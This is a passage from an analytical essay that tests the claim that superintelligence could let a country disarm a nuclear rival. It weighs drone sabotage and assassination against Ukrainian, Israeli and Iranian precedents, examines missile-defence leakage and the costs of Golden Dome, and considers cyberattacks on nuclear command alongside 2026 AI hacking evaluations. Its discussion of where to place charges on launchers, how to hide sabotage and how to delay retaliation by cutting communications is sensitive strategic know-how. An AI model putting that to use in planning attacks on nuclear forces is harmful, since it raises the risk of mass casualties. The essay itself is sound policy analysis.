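A blanket search therefore takes tens of millions of drones by day and hundreds of millions at night, so Aschenbrenner's "billions" would be enough. But the more drones the attacker sends, the more will break down in a field or fly into a window. A single find might not ruin the plan, since a government might take one strange drone for an ordinary spying device. But if people found only one drone in a million, a billion drones would mean a thousand finds, and the authorities would soon notice that they were all the same.

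Concentrating the drones on selected sites would be a much more plausible plan than covering the whole country with a swarm. If an attacker sent 100 drones to each of 1,000 sites, including China's silos, launcher garrisons, warhead stores and command posts, it would need 100,000 drones. Together they would weigh two tonnes, which a single lorry could carry. A drone hidden on a launcher in its garrison would travel with it when it left, so the attacker wouldn't have to find the launcher again. The plan works best in peacetime, when the launchers are in their garrisons, and the drones would have to be in place before a crisis began.

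The drones would also need a way to communicate. Ordinary phones can already send short messages by satellite, so a small radio would probably work outdoors, though not inside a tunnel. If a billion drones each reported once a day, they would send about 11,600 messages a second, and the defender might well notice the traffic. Drones could instead act at a preset time without communicating, but then nobody could postpone the attack or assign a new target to a drone that had lost its own.

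### Disabling a missile

If a quarter of a 20-gram drone's weight were explosive, it would carry five grams, compared with about 180 in a standard American hand grenade. A hundred such drones would together carry less than three grenades' worth, which would hardly damage the roughly 100-tonne door of an American Minuteman missile silo.

A mobile launcher is easier to damage than a silo. It has tyres, hydraulic lines, cables and antennas, and its missile sits in a canister rather than under 100 tonnes of concrete and steel. A few small charges in the right places might prevent a launch. Finding those places requires detailed drawings, which are sometimes poorly protected. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) describes a May 2025 report by German and Danish journalists that Russian military contractors had put documents, including blueprints for missile silos and bunkers,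 on a public procurement website.

Crews could repair a burst tyre or a cut hose, so the damage would have to happen shortly before the main strike or stay hidden until someone tried to launch. The closest precedent for hidden sabotage is Israel's September 2024 attack on the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah. Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, hid tiny amounts of explosive in pagers, which Hezbollah's members carried until the Mossad detonated them. ProPublica reports that the blasts killed 42 people and injured more than 3,500, by Hezbollah's count.

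The pagers are good evidence that small charges can sit unnoticed among an enemy's equipment and go off together. But Hezbollah bought the pagers, so they didn't have to infiltrate anything, and the Mossad had begun the plot ten years earlier. Nuclear forces presumably check their suppliers more carefully. Even so, the journalists who examined the Russian documents concluded that Russia's missile bases were probably buying German and Danish products, so a saboteur might have more success working through a supplier than sending in a swarm of drones.

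### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with drones it had smuggled into Russia. It used 117 of them, according to OPB's *Ukraine destroys Russian bombers with shocking barrage of drones* (2025), and some took off from a lorry parked beside a motorway. These quadcopters were far larger than mouse-sized drones and could carry far more explosive. Ukraine said it had spent a year and a half preparing.

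Estimates agree fairly well on how many aircraft were destroyed but not on how many were hit. Ukraine initially claimed 41 targets at four bases. US officials said up to 20 aircraft were hit and about 10 destroyed, according to Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) cites a senior NATO official who counted 40 damaged aircraft, 10 to 13 of them beyond repair. Liang counts about a dozen losses, based on official statements and satellite images: seven Tu-95MS bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo aircraft.

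The smuggling was a remarkable success, given that one of the bases, Belaya, is in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. But the attack would have failed as a disarming strike. Russia lost roughly 13 per cent of its approximately 52 Tu-95MS bombers, and about ten drones took off for each aircraft destroyed. All the confirmed losses were at two of the four bases, which suggests that drones sent to the same place tend to fail together.

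Bombers are also the easiest nuclear targets. They are parked in the open at airfields that anyone can find on satellite images, have thin skins, and may be full of fuel. Ukraine did not attack silos, submarines or mobile launchers, so its attack provides little evidence of whether small drones could damage them.

### Israel's drones inside Iran

Israel began its war with Iran on 13 June 2025 with drones that were already inside Iran. The Mossad had smuggled in parts for hundreds of quadcopters in suitcases, lorries and shipping containers, according to *Israel's Mossad Smuggled Drone Parts Ahead of 'Operation Rising Lion'* (2025), from the American think tank FDD. Some of the lorry drivers didn't know what they were carrying. At three in the morning, about 70 commandos attacked air-defence batteries and missile launchers with drones and missiles. CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots* reports that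 more than 200 aircraft followed, hitting over 100 targets.

The commandos' main achievement was to open the way for the aircraft. An Israeli official told ProPublica that they destroyed every air-defence battery on their list, while Iranian media reported that the commandos missed their targets. They also attacked at least one missile launcher, and Israeli analysts believe that Iran delayed its retaliation because it feared more attacks from inside the country. CSIS attributes Iran's weak initial response of about 100 drones to the shock of the combined attack.

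Iran still launched about 200 missiles in four barrages by early the next morning, according to Ynetnews' *In suitcases and trucks*, although ground teams had destroyed dozens of missiles intended for the opening hours. Israel had expected a much harsher response. Delaying and shrinking the retaliation was a great success against conventional missiles, but the same result would have been a catastrophe if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads.

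Israel's use of drones also depended heavily on people. Israel recruited Iranians and citizens of neighbouring countries, trained them for about five months and relied on smuggling routes across Iran's seven land borders. Many of the recruits hated their government. AI helped officers sort through the intelligence (Euronews, 2025), but agents had spent years collecting it. Recruits might be harder to find in China. The autonomous drones Aschenbrenner describes would need fewer recruits, but someone would still have to bring the drones in.

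### Killing the people who give the orders

Killing a person takes much less explosive than breaking a missile, so tiny drones are best suited to assassination. The hard part is finding the target. By June 2025, Israel had mapped the bedrooms of 11 Iranian nuclear scientists, and it killed all of them on the first morning of its attack that month. It also sent Iran's top commanders a fake message calling them to a meeting in an underground bunker, then bombed the bunker, killing 20. Aircraft carried out both attacks. The Mossad had come closer to Aschenbrenner's idea in 2020, when it killed a leading Iranian physicist with a remotely operated machine gun that used AI to recognise his face.

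The war that began on 28 February 2026 is a better test of whether killing leaders disarms a country. American and Israeli strikes that day killed at least 40 Iranian leaders, including the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the defence minister and the head of the Revolutionary Guards, according to reports collected by the Institute for the Study of War (2026). Michigan Public's *Iran fires missiles at Israel and Gulf states* (2026) reports that Iran responded immediately with missiles and drones. An Israeli correspondent counted 170 ballistic missiles fired by Iran that day.

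The Institute for the Study of War judged this retaliation much weaker than the one in June 2025. But the attackers were also bombing launchers and missile bases, so nobody can tell how much the leaders' deaths weakened it. Iran's foreign minister said the next day that military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were following general instructions they already had, according to Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026). Iran quickly replaced the dead leaders and kept fighting until the two sides reached a deal in June, according to Al-Monitor's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026).

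Iran had planned for this by spreading its commanders and weapons across the country over two decades, so that no single headquarters or leader was essential. Gulf News calls this doctrine "decentralised mosaic defence". A nuclear-armed state may be more vulnerable, because it wants tight control over its warheads. Chinese missile crews would apparently have to collect their warheads from storage before launching, and they would need an order to collect them. Killing the whole Chinese leadership without warning in peacetime could therefore delay retaliation far longer than it did in Iran.

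Goldstein and Salib make a similar point about the United States, where only the president can order a launch. They expect a government that feared assassination by drone to share that authority more widely. Killing its leaders would then be a less useful way to disarm it, but the risk of an unauthorised launch would rise.

In the early version of Aschenbrenner's claim, a smaller swarm only threatens the leaders. This would need far fewer drones but would give up surprise, because the threat works only if the leaders know about the drones, and they can then go underground or delegate launch authority.

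### Would the drones miss some?

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy raises the most specific objection to the drone plan in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025). (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Delaney imagines tiny drones that set off small explosions to temporarily block missile launch mechanisms. Delaney argues that such an attack is unlikely to succeed completely and could leave dozens of warheads for retaliation.

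Delaney gives no calculation for the figure of dozens, but it is a reasonable guess. If the drones blocked 95 per cent of China's silos and mobile launchers, about 24 would still work. Ukraine destroyed only about a dozen of the 41 parked aircraft it claimed to have hit, and parked aircraft are easier targets than silos or mobile launchers.

Even so, Delaney thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that a disarming strike would work, but Delaney doesn't treat it as decisive. A temporary blockage might also be enough if the drones were only the first stage of the attack, as in Iran. They would need to hold the silos shut only until the attacker's missiles arrived, though the rival would meanwhile try to fire every missile the drones had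 failed to block.

The best reply to all these doubts is that future drones needn't share the limits of today's. The ruby-throated hummingbird weighs about three grams before it fattens up for migration, and it can fly some 800 kilometres across the Gulf of Mexico without stopping. A tiny flying machine with a comparable range is therefore physically possible, but it would need fuel as energy-dense as fat and a motor about as efficient as a bird's muscles.

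A drone could also recharge from sunlight on the way. A solar panel of 10 square centimetres, at 20 per cent efficiency, would gather about one watt-hour on a sunny day. The drone in the 115-kilometre example has a 2.5 watt-hour battery, so one watt-hour a day would carry it about 46 kilometres, and it could cover 1,500 kilometres in about a month. It would have to sit in the sun for most of that time without anyone noticing. An attacker with a technological lead of 18 years or more might well manage this, and would then not need lorries or agents.

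The small payload is harder to overcome. The best explosives in use are only modestly more powerful than those of the Second World War, so five grams is still a very small charge. Superintelligence would have to make up for this by knowing exactly where to put it. That seems feasible for a launcher but much less so for a closed silo. A flying drone can't reach a submerged submarine, so Aschenbrenner's plan still depends on finding and sinking submarines by other means.

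Defenders can improve too, and the main disagreement is whether they would do so in time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a blog post, argues that today's deterrents only buy time, and that nuclear states without comparable AI won't strengthen them fast enough. Pimpale also expects countries with weaker AI to struggle to build countermeasures quickly. This is persuasive for defences that need new technology, such as radar that could pick out a mouse-sized drone among birds, but many defences against small drones are simpler. Soldiers can put fine mesh over ventilation shafts, park bombers in closed hangars and search each launcher before it leaves its garrison.

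The defender needs to know about the threat before it can take these precautions, and Ukraine has made the threat much harder to overlook. The day after the attack on the bombers, the US Air Force's chief of staff, General David Allvin, said that Americans might wonder what they would do if someone attacked them the same way.

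## Missile defence with thousands of interceptors per missile

A first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of Russia's dispersed mobile launchers would leave about 30 warheads, and the attacker would need a defence that could stop them. Aschenbrenner expects such a defence because better sensors and targeting would make interceptors more effective, as he thinks Israel has already shown against Iran, and because an industrial explosion would let robot factories build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

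### Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that Iran launched 300 missiles at Israel and that Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" of them. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts the attack at about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles, so more than half of the weapons were drones. The drones and cruise missiles either failed or were shot down. About half of the ballistic missiles also failed, leaving about 60. Roughly ten of those hit their targets, two air bases and a radar site, and perhaps another ten landed too far away to count as hits.

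The study group concludes that the defenders intercepted 60 to 80 per cent of the ballistic missiles that did not break down on their own. The 99 per cent figure includes drones, which were much easier targets, and must also count missiles that broke down as interceptions.

Iran gave advance warning, so Israel, the United States, France, Britain and Jordan had time to prepare. This weakens Aschenbrenner's comparison less than it seems to, because a country that launched a first strike would also know when to expect retaliation.

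Missile defence has improved a great deal since the 1991 Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's other example. In that war, American Patriot batteries almost completely failed to stop Iraq's modified Scuds, and a congressional investigation found little evidence that they had hit more than a few. Over the next 33 years, ordinary progress raised the interception rate against shorter-range missiles from near zero to between 60 and 80 per cent. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a country could transform its missile defence if it could fit decades of research into a few years.

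### Later Iranian attacks

In October 2024 Iran fired 180 to 200 ballistic missiles at Israel, this time without the drones. In satellite images, analysts counted more than 30 impacts at Nevatim air base alone, so at least 15 per cent of the missiles got through. Israel may have let some of them land to save interceptors for its cities. American destroyers fired about a dozen interceptors to help.

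Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in the 12-day war of June 2025, and Israel's military put its interception rate at 86 per cent. According to American press reports, US forces fired between 100 and 150 THAAD interceptors (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense, a system for stopping short- and medium-range missiles). That was about a quarter of the US stock, and the United States was buying only about a dozen a year. Replacing 100 at that rate would take about eight years.

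Iran could still attack in early June 2026, more than three months after the United States and Israel resumed bombing its launchers and missile bases. A conventional war gives the defender time to reload and keep hunting launchers between attacks, but nuclear retaliation might consist of one salvo.

A nuclear missile that gets through also does far more damage than a conventional one. If 1 per cent of 300 conventional missiles reach their targets, three warheads of about half a tonne each explode. A 100-kiloton nuclear warhead has the explosive power of 200,000 such warheads. The American Physical Society estimates that one nuclear warhead over a major American city could kill a million people.

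Suppose a defence faces 30 surviving warheads. If each has a 14 per cent chance of getting through, as with Israel's defence in June 2025, about four would arrive on average, and the chance that none would is about 1 per cent. If each has a 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one arrives is 26 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰). To reduce that to 3 per cent, the defence would need a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each warhead. Aschenbrenner's promise of victory "without taking significant casualties" therefore requires a far better defence than Israel's, against faster missiles.

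### Why intercontinental missiles are harder to stop

The Iranian missiles travelled about 1,000 kilometres at roughly 3 kilometres a second. Intercontinental missiles travel 10,000 kilometres or more at over 7 kilometres a second. Their flight has three phases, and each poses a different problem for the defence.

A missile's boost phase, while its engines burn, lasts three to five minutes. During this phase the missile is a bright, fragile target that hasn't released its warheads, but few interceptors can reach it in time.

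The midcourse phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes, long enough for several interception attempts. But the warhead is coasting through space, where there is no air to slow light objects, so a balloon of thin metal-coated plastic follows the same path as a warhead weighing hundreds of kilograms. A missile can therefore release many decoys that look like warheads to radar and heat sensors. The rival can also enclose the real warhead in a balloon, so that the defence has to find one balloon among many.

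The terminal phase lasts less than a minute, and the atmosphere strips away the light decoys only in about the last ten seconds. An interceptor has to be close to the warhead's target to hit the warhead in that time, so one battery can defend a city but not a country.

A single system now defends the continental United States against intercontinental missiles, using 44 interceptors in Alaska and California that aim for the midcourse phase. The American Physical Society's study group considered attacks by one or ten North Korean missiles. It judged that American defences have little ability to stop them and probably won't improve much in the next 15 years. The group left out Russia and China, whose missiles are more numerous and more sophisticated. When the study first appeared in 2022, the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed its findings, citing recent successful tests and a favourable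 report from the Pentagon's own testers, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022).

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* likewise argues that Israel's results against Iran are not evidence that a national American defence would work. It is not independent of the physicists' study, because Laura Grego, who co-chaired that study, is also at the Union of Concerned Scientists. Still, the differences in speed and decoys don't depend on anyone's view of missile defence.

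### More interceptors against the same warhead

If interceptors fail independently, firing more of them quickly reduces the leakage, which is the share of warheads that get through. If each interceptor has a probability p of destroying a warhead, the chance that the warhead survives n of them is

L = (1 − p)ⁿ

On this formula, Aschenbrenner's thousands of interceptors could almost certainly stop a warhead even if each one were very unreliable. If each had a 1 per cent chance of success, a warhead facing 2,000 of them would have about two chances in a billion of surviving.

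But interceptors that share a design and a radar network can all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a probability c that the rival's decoys or other countermeasures defeat every interceptor in the same way. Then

L = c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ

The leakage can't fall below c, however many interceptors the defence fires. In the table, countermeasures are assumed to work 10 per cent of the time, and each interceptor is assumed to have a 50 per cent chance of success when they don't.

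| Interceptors per warhead | Leakage if failures are independent | Leakage with a 10% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 2 | 25% | 32.5% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 15.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 2,000 | practically 0 | 10% |

Thousands of interceptors would help a great deal against ordinary decoys, because the defence wouldn't have to work out which object was the warhead. With 2,000 interceptors per missile, it could fire ten at each of 200 objects. The rival could add more balloon decoys, which are cheap and light, but they would all have to fit on the missile.

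Other countermeasures don't depend on outnumbering the interceptors. If a warhead is inside a large balloon, an interceptor can pierce the balloon and miss the warhead. A nuclear explosion in space can blind the defence's sensors. The American Physical Society calculates that a one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of ionised gas more than 400 kilometres across, and radars would have trouble tracking anything behind it. An interceptor might cause such an explosion by hitting a warhead.

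Better analysis might defeat some of these methods. A balloon with a warhead inside may cool or wobble differently from an empty one, and a superintelligence might detect the difference. But the rival can change the shapes, coatings and temperatures of its decoys, and the defence may not see the new ones until they are used in an attack.

### Interceptors in orbit

Destroying missiles during the boost phase would avoid most of the decoy problem. Ground- and ship-based interceptors would have to be within about 500 kilometres of the missile's path, and China's silo field near Yumen is much farther than that from the sea. The interceptors would therefore have to be in orbit, where each would spend most of its time out of range. The absentee ratio is the number that must be in orbit for each one within range.

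The American Physical Society estimated how many orbiting interceptors a defence would need against two types of North Korean missile. The Hwasong-15 uses liquid fuel and burns for 289 seconds, while the Hwasong-18 uses solid fuel and burns for about 170. Each interceptor can reach only about half as far during the shorter burn, so covering the same area takes about four times as many.

| | One missile | Ten missiles at once |
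|---|---|---|
| Liquid fuel, interceptors fired automatically | 400 | 4,000 |
| Liquid fuel, 30 seconds to decide | 500 | 5,500 |
| Solid fuel, interceptors fired automatically | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Solid fuel, 30 seconds to decide | 3,600 | 36,000 |

These figures assume perfectly reliable interceptors and don't cover the northern parts of the United States, so a real system would need more interceptors. Aschenbrenner doesn't explain his figure of "thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile", but it is about what the physics requires for a boost-phase defence against solid-fuel missiles.

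China has about 475 silos and mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, mostly for solid-fuel types, and its new silo fields are at about the same latitude as North Korea. If China fired one missile from each almost simultaneously, the defence would need about 760,000 orbiting interceptors. That is probably an overestimate, because widely separated launches would be within range of different interceptors.

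A defence that only had to stop the missiles a first strike missed would be much smaller. If 24 Chinese launchers survived, the same calculation gives about 38,000 interceptors. Pimpale proposes tens of thousands, which fits this case. Surviving submarines would add to the number. Russian missiles would also require different orbits, because their launch sites are farther north.

Aschenbrenner mentions lasers in *From AGI to Superintelligence* but not in the nuclear passage. Their beams would travel at the speed of light. The American Physical Society cites an estimate that a three-megawatt laser could disable a solid-fuel missile from up to 300 kilometres away if it stayed on target for 5 to 20 seconds. The US Navy's current shipborne laser has 60 kilowatts of power, one-fiftieth as much, and destroys only soft targets at short range. The society's study group doesn't expect lasers to be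 able to stop intercontinental missiles within the next 15 years. At ten times the normal speed, 15 years of research would take a year and a half, but engineers would still have to get the lasers into position.

### Golden Dome

The United States is already trying to build a national missile defence with interceptors in orbit. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the military to design what is now called Golden Dome. Scoles's *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* describes the orbital part as a vast constellation of weapons that doesn't yet exist.

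Trump said in May 2025 that Golden Dome would cost $175 billion. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, now puts the cost at $185 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) that a system broadly like the one Trump ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute has projected costs from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on the interceptors in space, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

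The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that CBO's notional system has 7,800 armed satellites, which could engage only ten missiles at once. Without them the system's cost would drop to $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026), so the orbital layer accounts for about $743 billion. Air resistance would make the satellites fall out of orbit within about five years, so the United States would have to build some 31,000 of them over 20 years, at roughly $24 million each, including launch and operation. CBO expects that even this system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

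Guetlein rejects such estimates. He told lawmakers that outside groups take the cost of an older system and "multiply it out", according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Tom Karako, a missile defence expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, noted that CBO had to make assumptions about the number and types of interceptors. Some of the gap between CBO's estimate and Guetlein's may come from differences in the assumed design. The Space Force has awarded 12 companies prototype agreements worth up to $3.2 billion for orbiting interceptors, but MeriTalk reports that these weapons may not be part of the final system. Even without them, CBO's estimate is more than twice Guetlein's figure.

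The Pentagon wants an initial Golden Dome capability by the summer of 2028 and the whole system by 2035. The initial phase is meant only to deter an attack on American leaders and a limited strike by a rogue state, according to Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout*. The first large tests, in 2026, mainly checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Guetlein warned in August that disagreements in Congress over funding had put the programme at risk. Motor problems delayed the new ground-based interceptor for the existing system by 18 months, as Novelly (2026) reported in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*.

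Harrison told Defense One that building prototypes won't show whether orbiting interceptors can keep pace with a growing number of missiles. According to CBO's figures, the system needs 780 satellites for each missile launched in the same salvo.

### What cheap production would change

Much of the current scepticism about missile defence is about cost. The American Physical Society estimates that an extra intercontinental missile costs about $20 million and that countering it from orbit would cost about 1,000 times as much. A rival could therefore defeat the system by building a few more missiles.

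An industrial explosion would weaken that argument, and costs have already begun to fall. The 1,000-fold estimate uses 2012 prices of $32 million to $54 million per tonne of equipment built and put into orbit. Starlink, SpaceX's network of communications satellites, planned to build and launch its satellites for about $3 million a tonne. The study group assumes that an interceptor and its support equipment weigh about 600 kilograms, so 38,000 of them would cost about $70 billion at Starlink's prices, a small fraction of what CBO expects Golden Dome to cost. The group doubts that a military programme could match those prices and still be reliable enough.

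Pimpale expects AI to cut hardware costs tenfold, which would bring the price down to $7 billion. Pimpale also illustrates how the cost ratio could flip, but in that example the cost of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while a missile still costs $1 million. With a tenfold fall, the interceptor would cost $1 million, the same as the missile.

Orbiting interceptors need a much larger fall in cost because of the absentee ratio. Countering one extra solid-fuel missile takes 1,600 of them, or about $2.9 billion at Starlink's prices. A tenfold price cut would reduce this to $290 million, still more than 14 times the price of the missile. The defence could afford to outspend the attacker by that much if its economy had grown enough. Growth could cover the difference in two years at Aschenbrenner's fastest rate, but would take more than ten years at 30 per cent a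 year.

Robot factories could also build enough short-range interceptors to cover the whole country. These could wait to launch until the atmosphere had stripped away the decoys. In ten seconds, an interceptor averaging 3 kilometres a second travels 30 kilometres. About 2,900 batteries with that range could cover the contiguous United States, ignoring gaps. The rival might aim all 30 of its surviving warheads at one place, so each battery would need enough interceptors for all of them. At four per warhead, the total is about 350,000 interceptors, well below the "millions" in Aschenbrenner's essay. No current programme is close to this scale, but such a defence is probably the best use for his factories. Its main weakness is another shared failure, because a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere could blind the sensors that every nearby battery relies on.

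### What the rival could do in the meantime

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts that a defence might stop what a first strike missed, but argues that building one would take years and give the rival time to respond. The essay uses the Trump administration's three-year estimate for Golden Dome and calls it generous. Trump's order described the plan openly, and a rival could count the satellites as they went up.

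The smaller system might not take that long. If each of SpaceX's Starship rockets carried 100 tonnes, as Elon Musk says they will, 38,000 interceptors would need about 230 launches. A leader with cheap rockets and finished designs might manage that in a year. The rival's quickest response would be to load more warheads onto its existing missiles, which would do little against a boost-phase defence but would make every missile that got through more destructive. It could also put its launchers on higher alert so that fewer were caught by surprise. Nuclear weapons delivered by torpedo or smuggled across a border would avoid the interceptors.

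The rival could also attack the satellites. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) argues that orbiting interceptors would be an expensive but brittle defence, and that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures. China has reportedly fired a weapon from a satellite in a test (Novelly, 2026, *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*). A rival could open a gap by destroying only the few interceptors within range of its launch sites. The American Physical Society estimates that the movement of the other satellites would close the gap in about 200 seconds, but a solid-fuel missile finishes its boost phase in about 170.

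## Hacking and remote deactivation

A rival might never see the preparations for a cyberattack, though it could count interceptors as they went into orbit. Hacking also needs no robot factories, so it matters most to the early version of Aschenbrenner's claim, in which a country only months ahead wins. In Situational Awareness he writes that superhuman hacking could "cripple much of an adversary's military force". That could decide a conventional war, but an attacker who crippled much of a nuclear force would still face retaliation from the rest. His other idea, a technology that deactivates every warhead from a distance, would prevent nuclear retaliation if it existed.

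### What a hacker could reach

Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that American nuclear command and control consists of more than 150 systems. They include satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, ground radars, command posts, and the links that carry orders to the crews. A hacker might blind the sensors so that leaders learn of an attack too late, stop an order from getting through, or forge an order to stand down.

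Sam Winter-Levy, Lalwani's co-author, called cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten these systems and the hardest to assess. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground and would probably survive a direct nuclear hit, so better targeting would not help against them. But the people inside still have to communicate with their forces, and Winter-Levy thinks some countries' nuclear networks may already have exploitable flaws.

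The weapons are a much less promising target. Goldstein and Salib point out that the weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. The first atomic bombs contained no computing equipment at all, and although modern missiles use microprocessors for guidance, they could work with technology from the 1950s. Goldstein and Salib do allow that AI might attack the systems that transmit launch orders.

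Old equipment also gives some protection. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Such machines can have many flaws, and a superintelligence with a copy of their software might find the flaws within hours. But the machines are hard to attack because they have few outside connections and outsiders don't have the software. New digital equipment could weaken both protections.

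Launch crews are another barrier. They check an order against codes they already hold, and in the United States more than one officer must act. A hacker who controlled a crew's screen would still have to fool people trained to be suspicious of what it showed. Aschenbrenner suggests that an AI might trick opposing generals, but that would not necessarily deceive every crew that might receive a real order.

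In 2010, an equipment fault at a base in Wyoming cut launch officers off from 50 of the 450 American Minuteman missiles for most of an hour, longer than an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. The other missiles were unaffected, and the Air Force said that an airborne command post could still have launched the 50. To disable all 450, a hacker would have had to cause the same fault everywhere and stop the aircraft as well.

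### Stuxnet

Aschenbrenner's example of a successful attack on an isolated system is Stuxnet. He told Patel that the United States had "infiltrated an air-gapped atomic weapons program", meaning one with no connection to outside networks. He was arguing that people underrate state espionage, and he wanted American AI companies to protect their secrets better. He later spoke of doing the same to Chinese data centres. He didn't present Stuxnet as a way to disable warheads.

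Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet computer worm in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility. The worm got into Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and made the centrifuges run at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It is good evidence that isolating computers from outside networks can fail to protect them, and that an attacker can hide sabotage from the people watching the equipment.

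Stuxnet is much weaker evidence for a disarming strike. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz over several months, and Iran replaced them. An attack that disabled the same share of China's 475 silos and mobile launchers would leave about 420 working. The worm also spread beyond Natanz, which is how researchers found it.

In 2011 the New York Times reported that Israel had tested the Stuxnet worm on centrifuges of the same type as Iran's, a design that had circulated on the black market for years. An attacker probably could not run such a test before targeting Russia's nuclear arsenal, because nobody sells copies of its launch system.

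This is close to Winter-Levy's main objection to a cyberattack on nuclear command. The attacker can't test its software on the real network, because the victim might take the test for the start of a first strike. It has to practise on a model, whose accuracy depends on how much the attacker knows about some of the most secret systems in the world. The objection would be weaker if the attacker could steal the network's software first. But Winter-Levy also notes that hackers would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time, and the longer they stay, the more likely the victim is to discover them. A government that found them could not easily tell whether they were spying or preparing for war.

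### Delaying retaliation

Winter-Levy suggested that a cyberattack with only temporary effects could delay a response, giving the attacker time to find the defender's submarines and mobile launchers. How much the delay would help depends on where the weapons are.

A well-timed half-hour interruption of communications could keep missiles in silos or on garrisoned mobile launchers from being launched on warning, because the attacker's missiles would land before the launch order arrived. China is especially exposed in peacetime, since its crews would apparently need an order just to collect their warheads.

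A delay would help an attacker much less against submarines at sea, because finding even one could take weeks. A hacker would have to block the submarine's orders for all that time, and navies can send them by several kinds of radio. Winter-Levy expects states to keep redundant networks that use different frequencies and software, and some parts may not be digital. A flaw in one network might therefore not exist in another.

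The attack also has to stay hidden. If satellites and radars all went dark at once, a government would have good reason to think missiles were on their way, and in a crisis it might launch without waiting for confirmation. The hacker could avoid this by showing operators normal readings, as Stuxnet did at Natanz, but would have to falsify every independent source the operators could compare.

Some countries have also planned for the loss of communications. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. If the commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he opens the letter, which may tell him to retaliate. Russia inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which was meant to ensure a launch if the leadership was destroyed. Accounts differ on how much of the decision it leaves to people. Cutting communications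 would not disarm either country, and might trigger the retaliation the attacker wanted to prevent.

Goldstein and Salib expect that more countries might adopt such systems if they feared AI. They describe one that would launch automatically unless someone sent it a coded message at regular intervals. Blocking the messages would trigger a launch, so a hacker trying to prevent one would have to forge them, which would mean breaking or stealing the code. Such a system would strongly deter cyberattacks, but it would also be a terrible risk to everyone, because a broken cable could interrupt the messages and start a war.

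### AI hacking in December 2026

AI has become much better at hacking since November 2025, when 80,000 Hours recorded its interview with Winter-Levy and Lalwani. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated networks. One, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company and requires 32 steps to take over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

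Eight months later, models had beaten a much harder network called Zero Energy. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. OpenAI's two Astra models found their own way in on every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never found a way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

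The institute switched off the models' safeguards against misuse for the tests, as a government planning a cyberattack would. But the tests were easier than an attack on a nuclear command system in two ways. No security team was watching the network, whereas nuclear command systems have people on duty all the time. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models a head start, and getting the first foothold in an isolated network may be the hardest part of the attack.

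Twelve successes in 12 attempts fall far short of demonstrating the reliability that a disarming strike needs. A model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The institute was testing whether the models could do it at all, and 12 attempts are plenty for that.

Another result, from the same week, concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and shows who sent them. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Three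 days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move to such standards faster (Otto, 2026).

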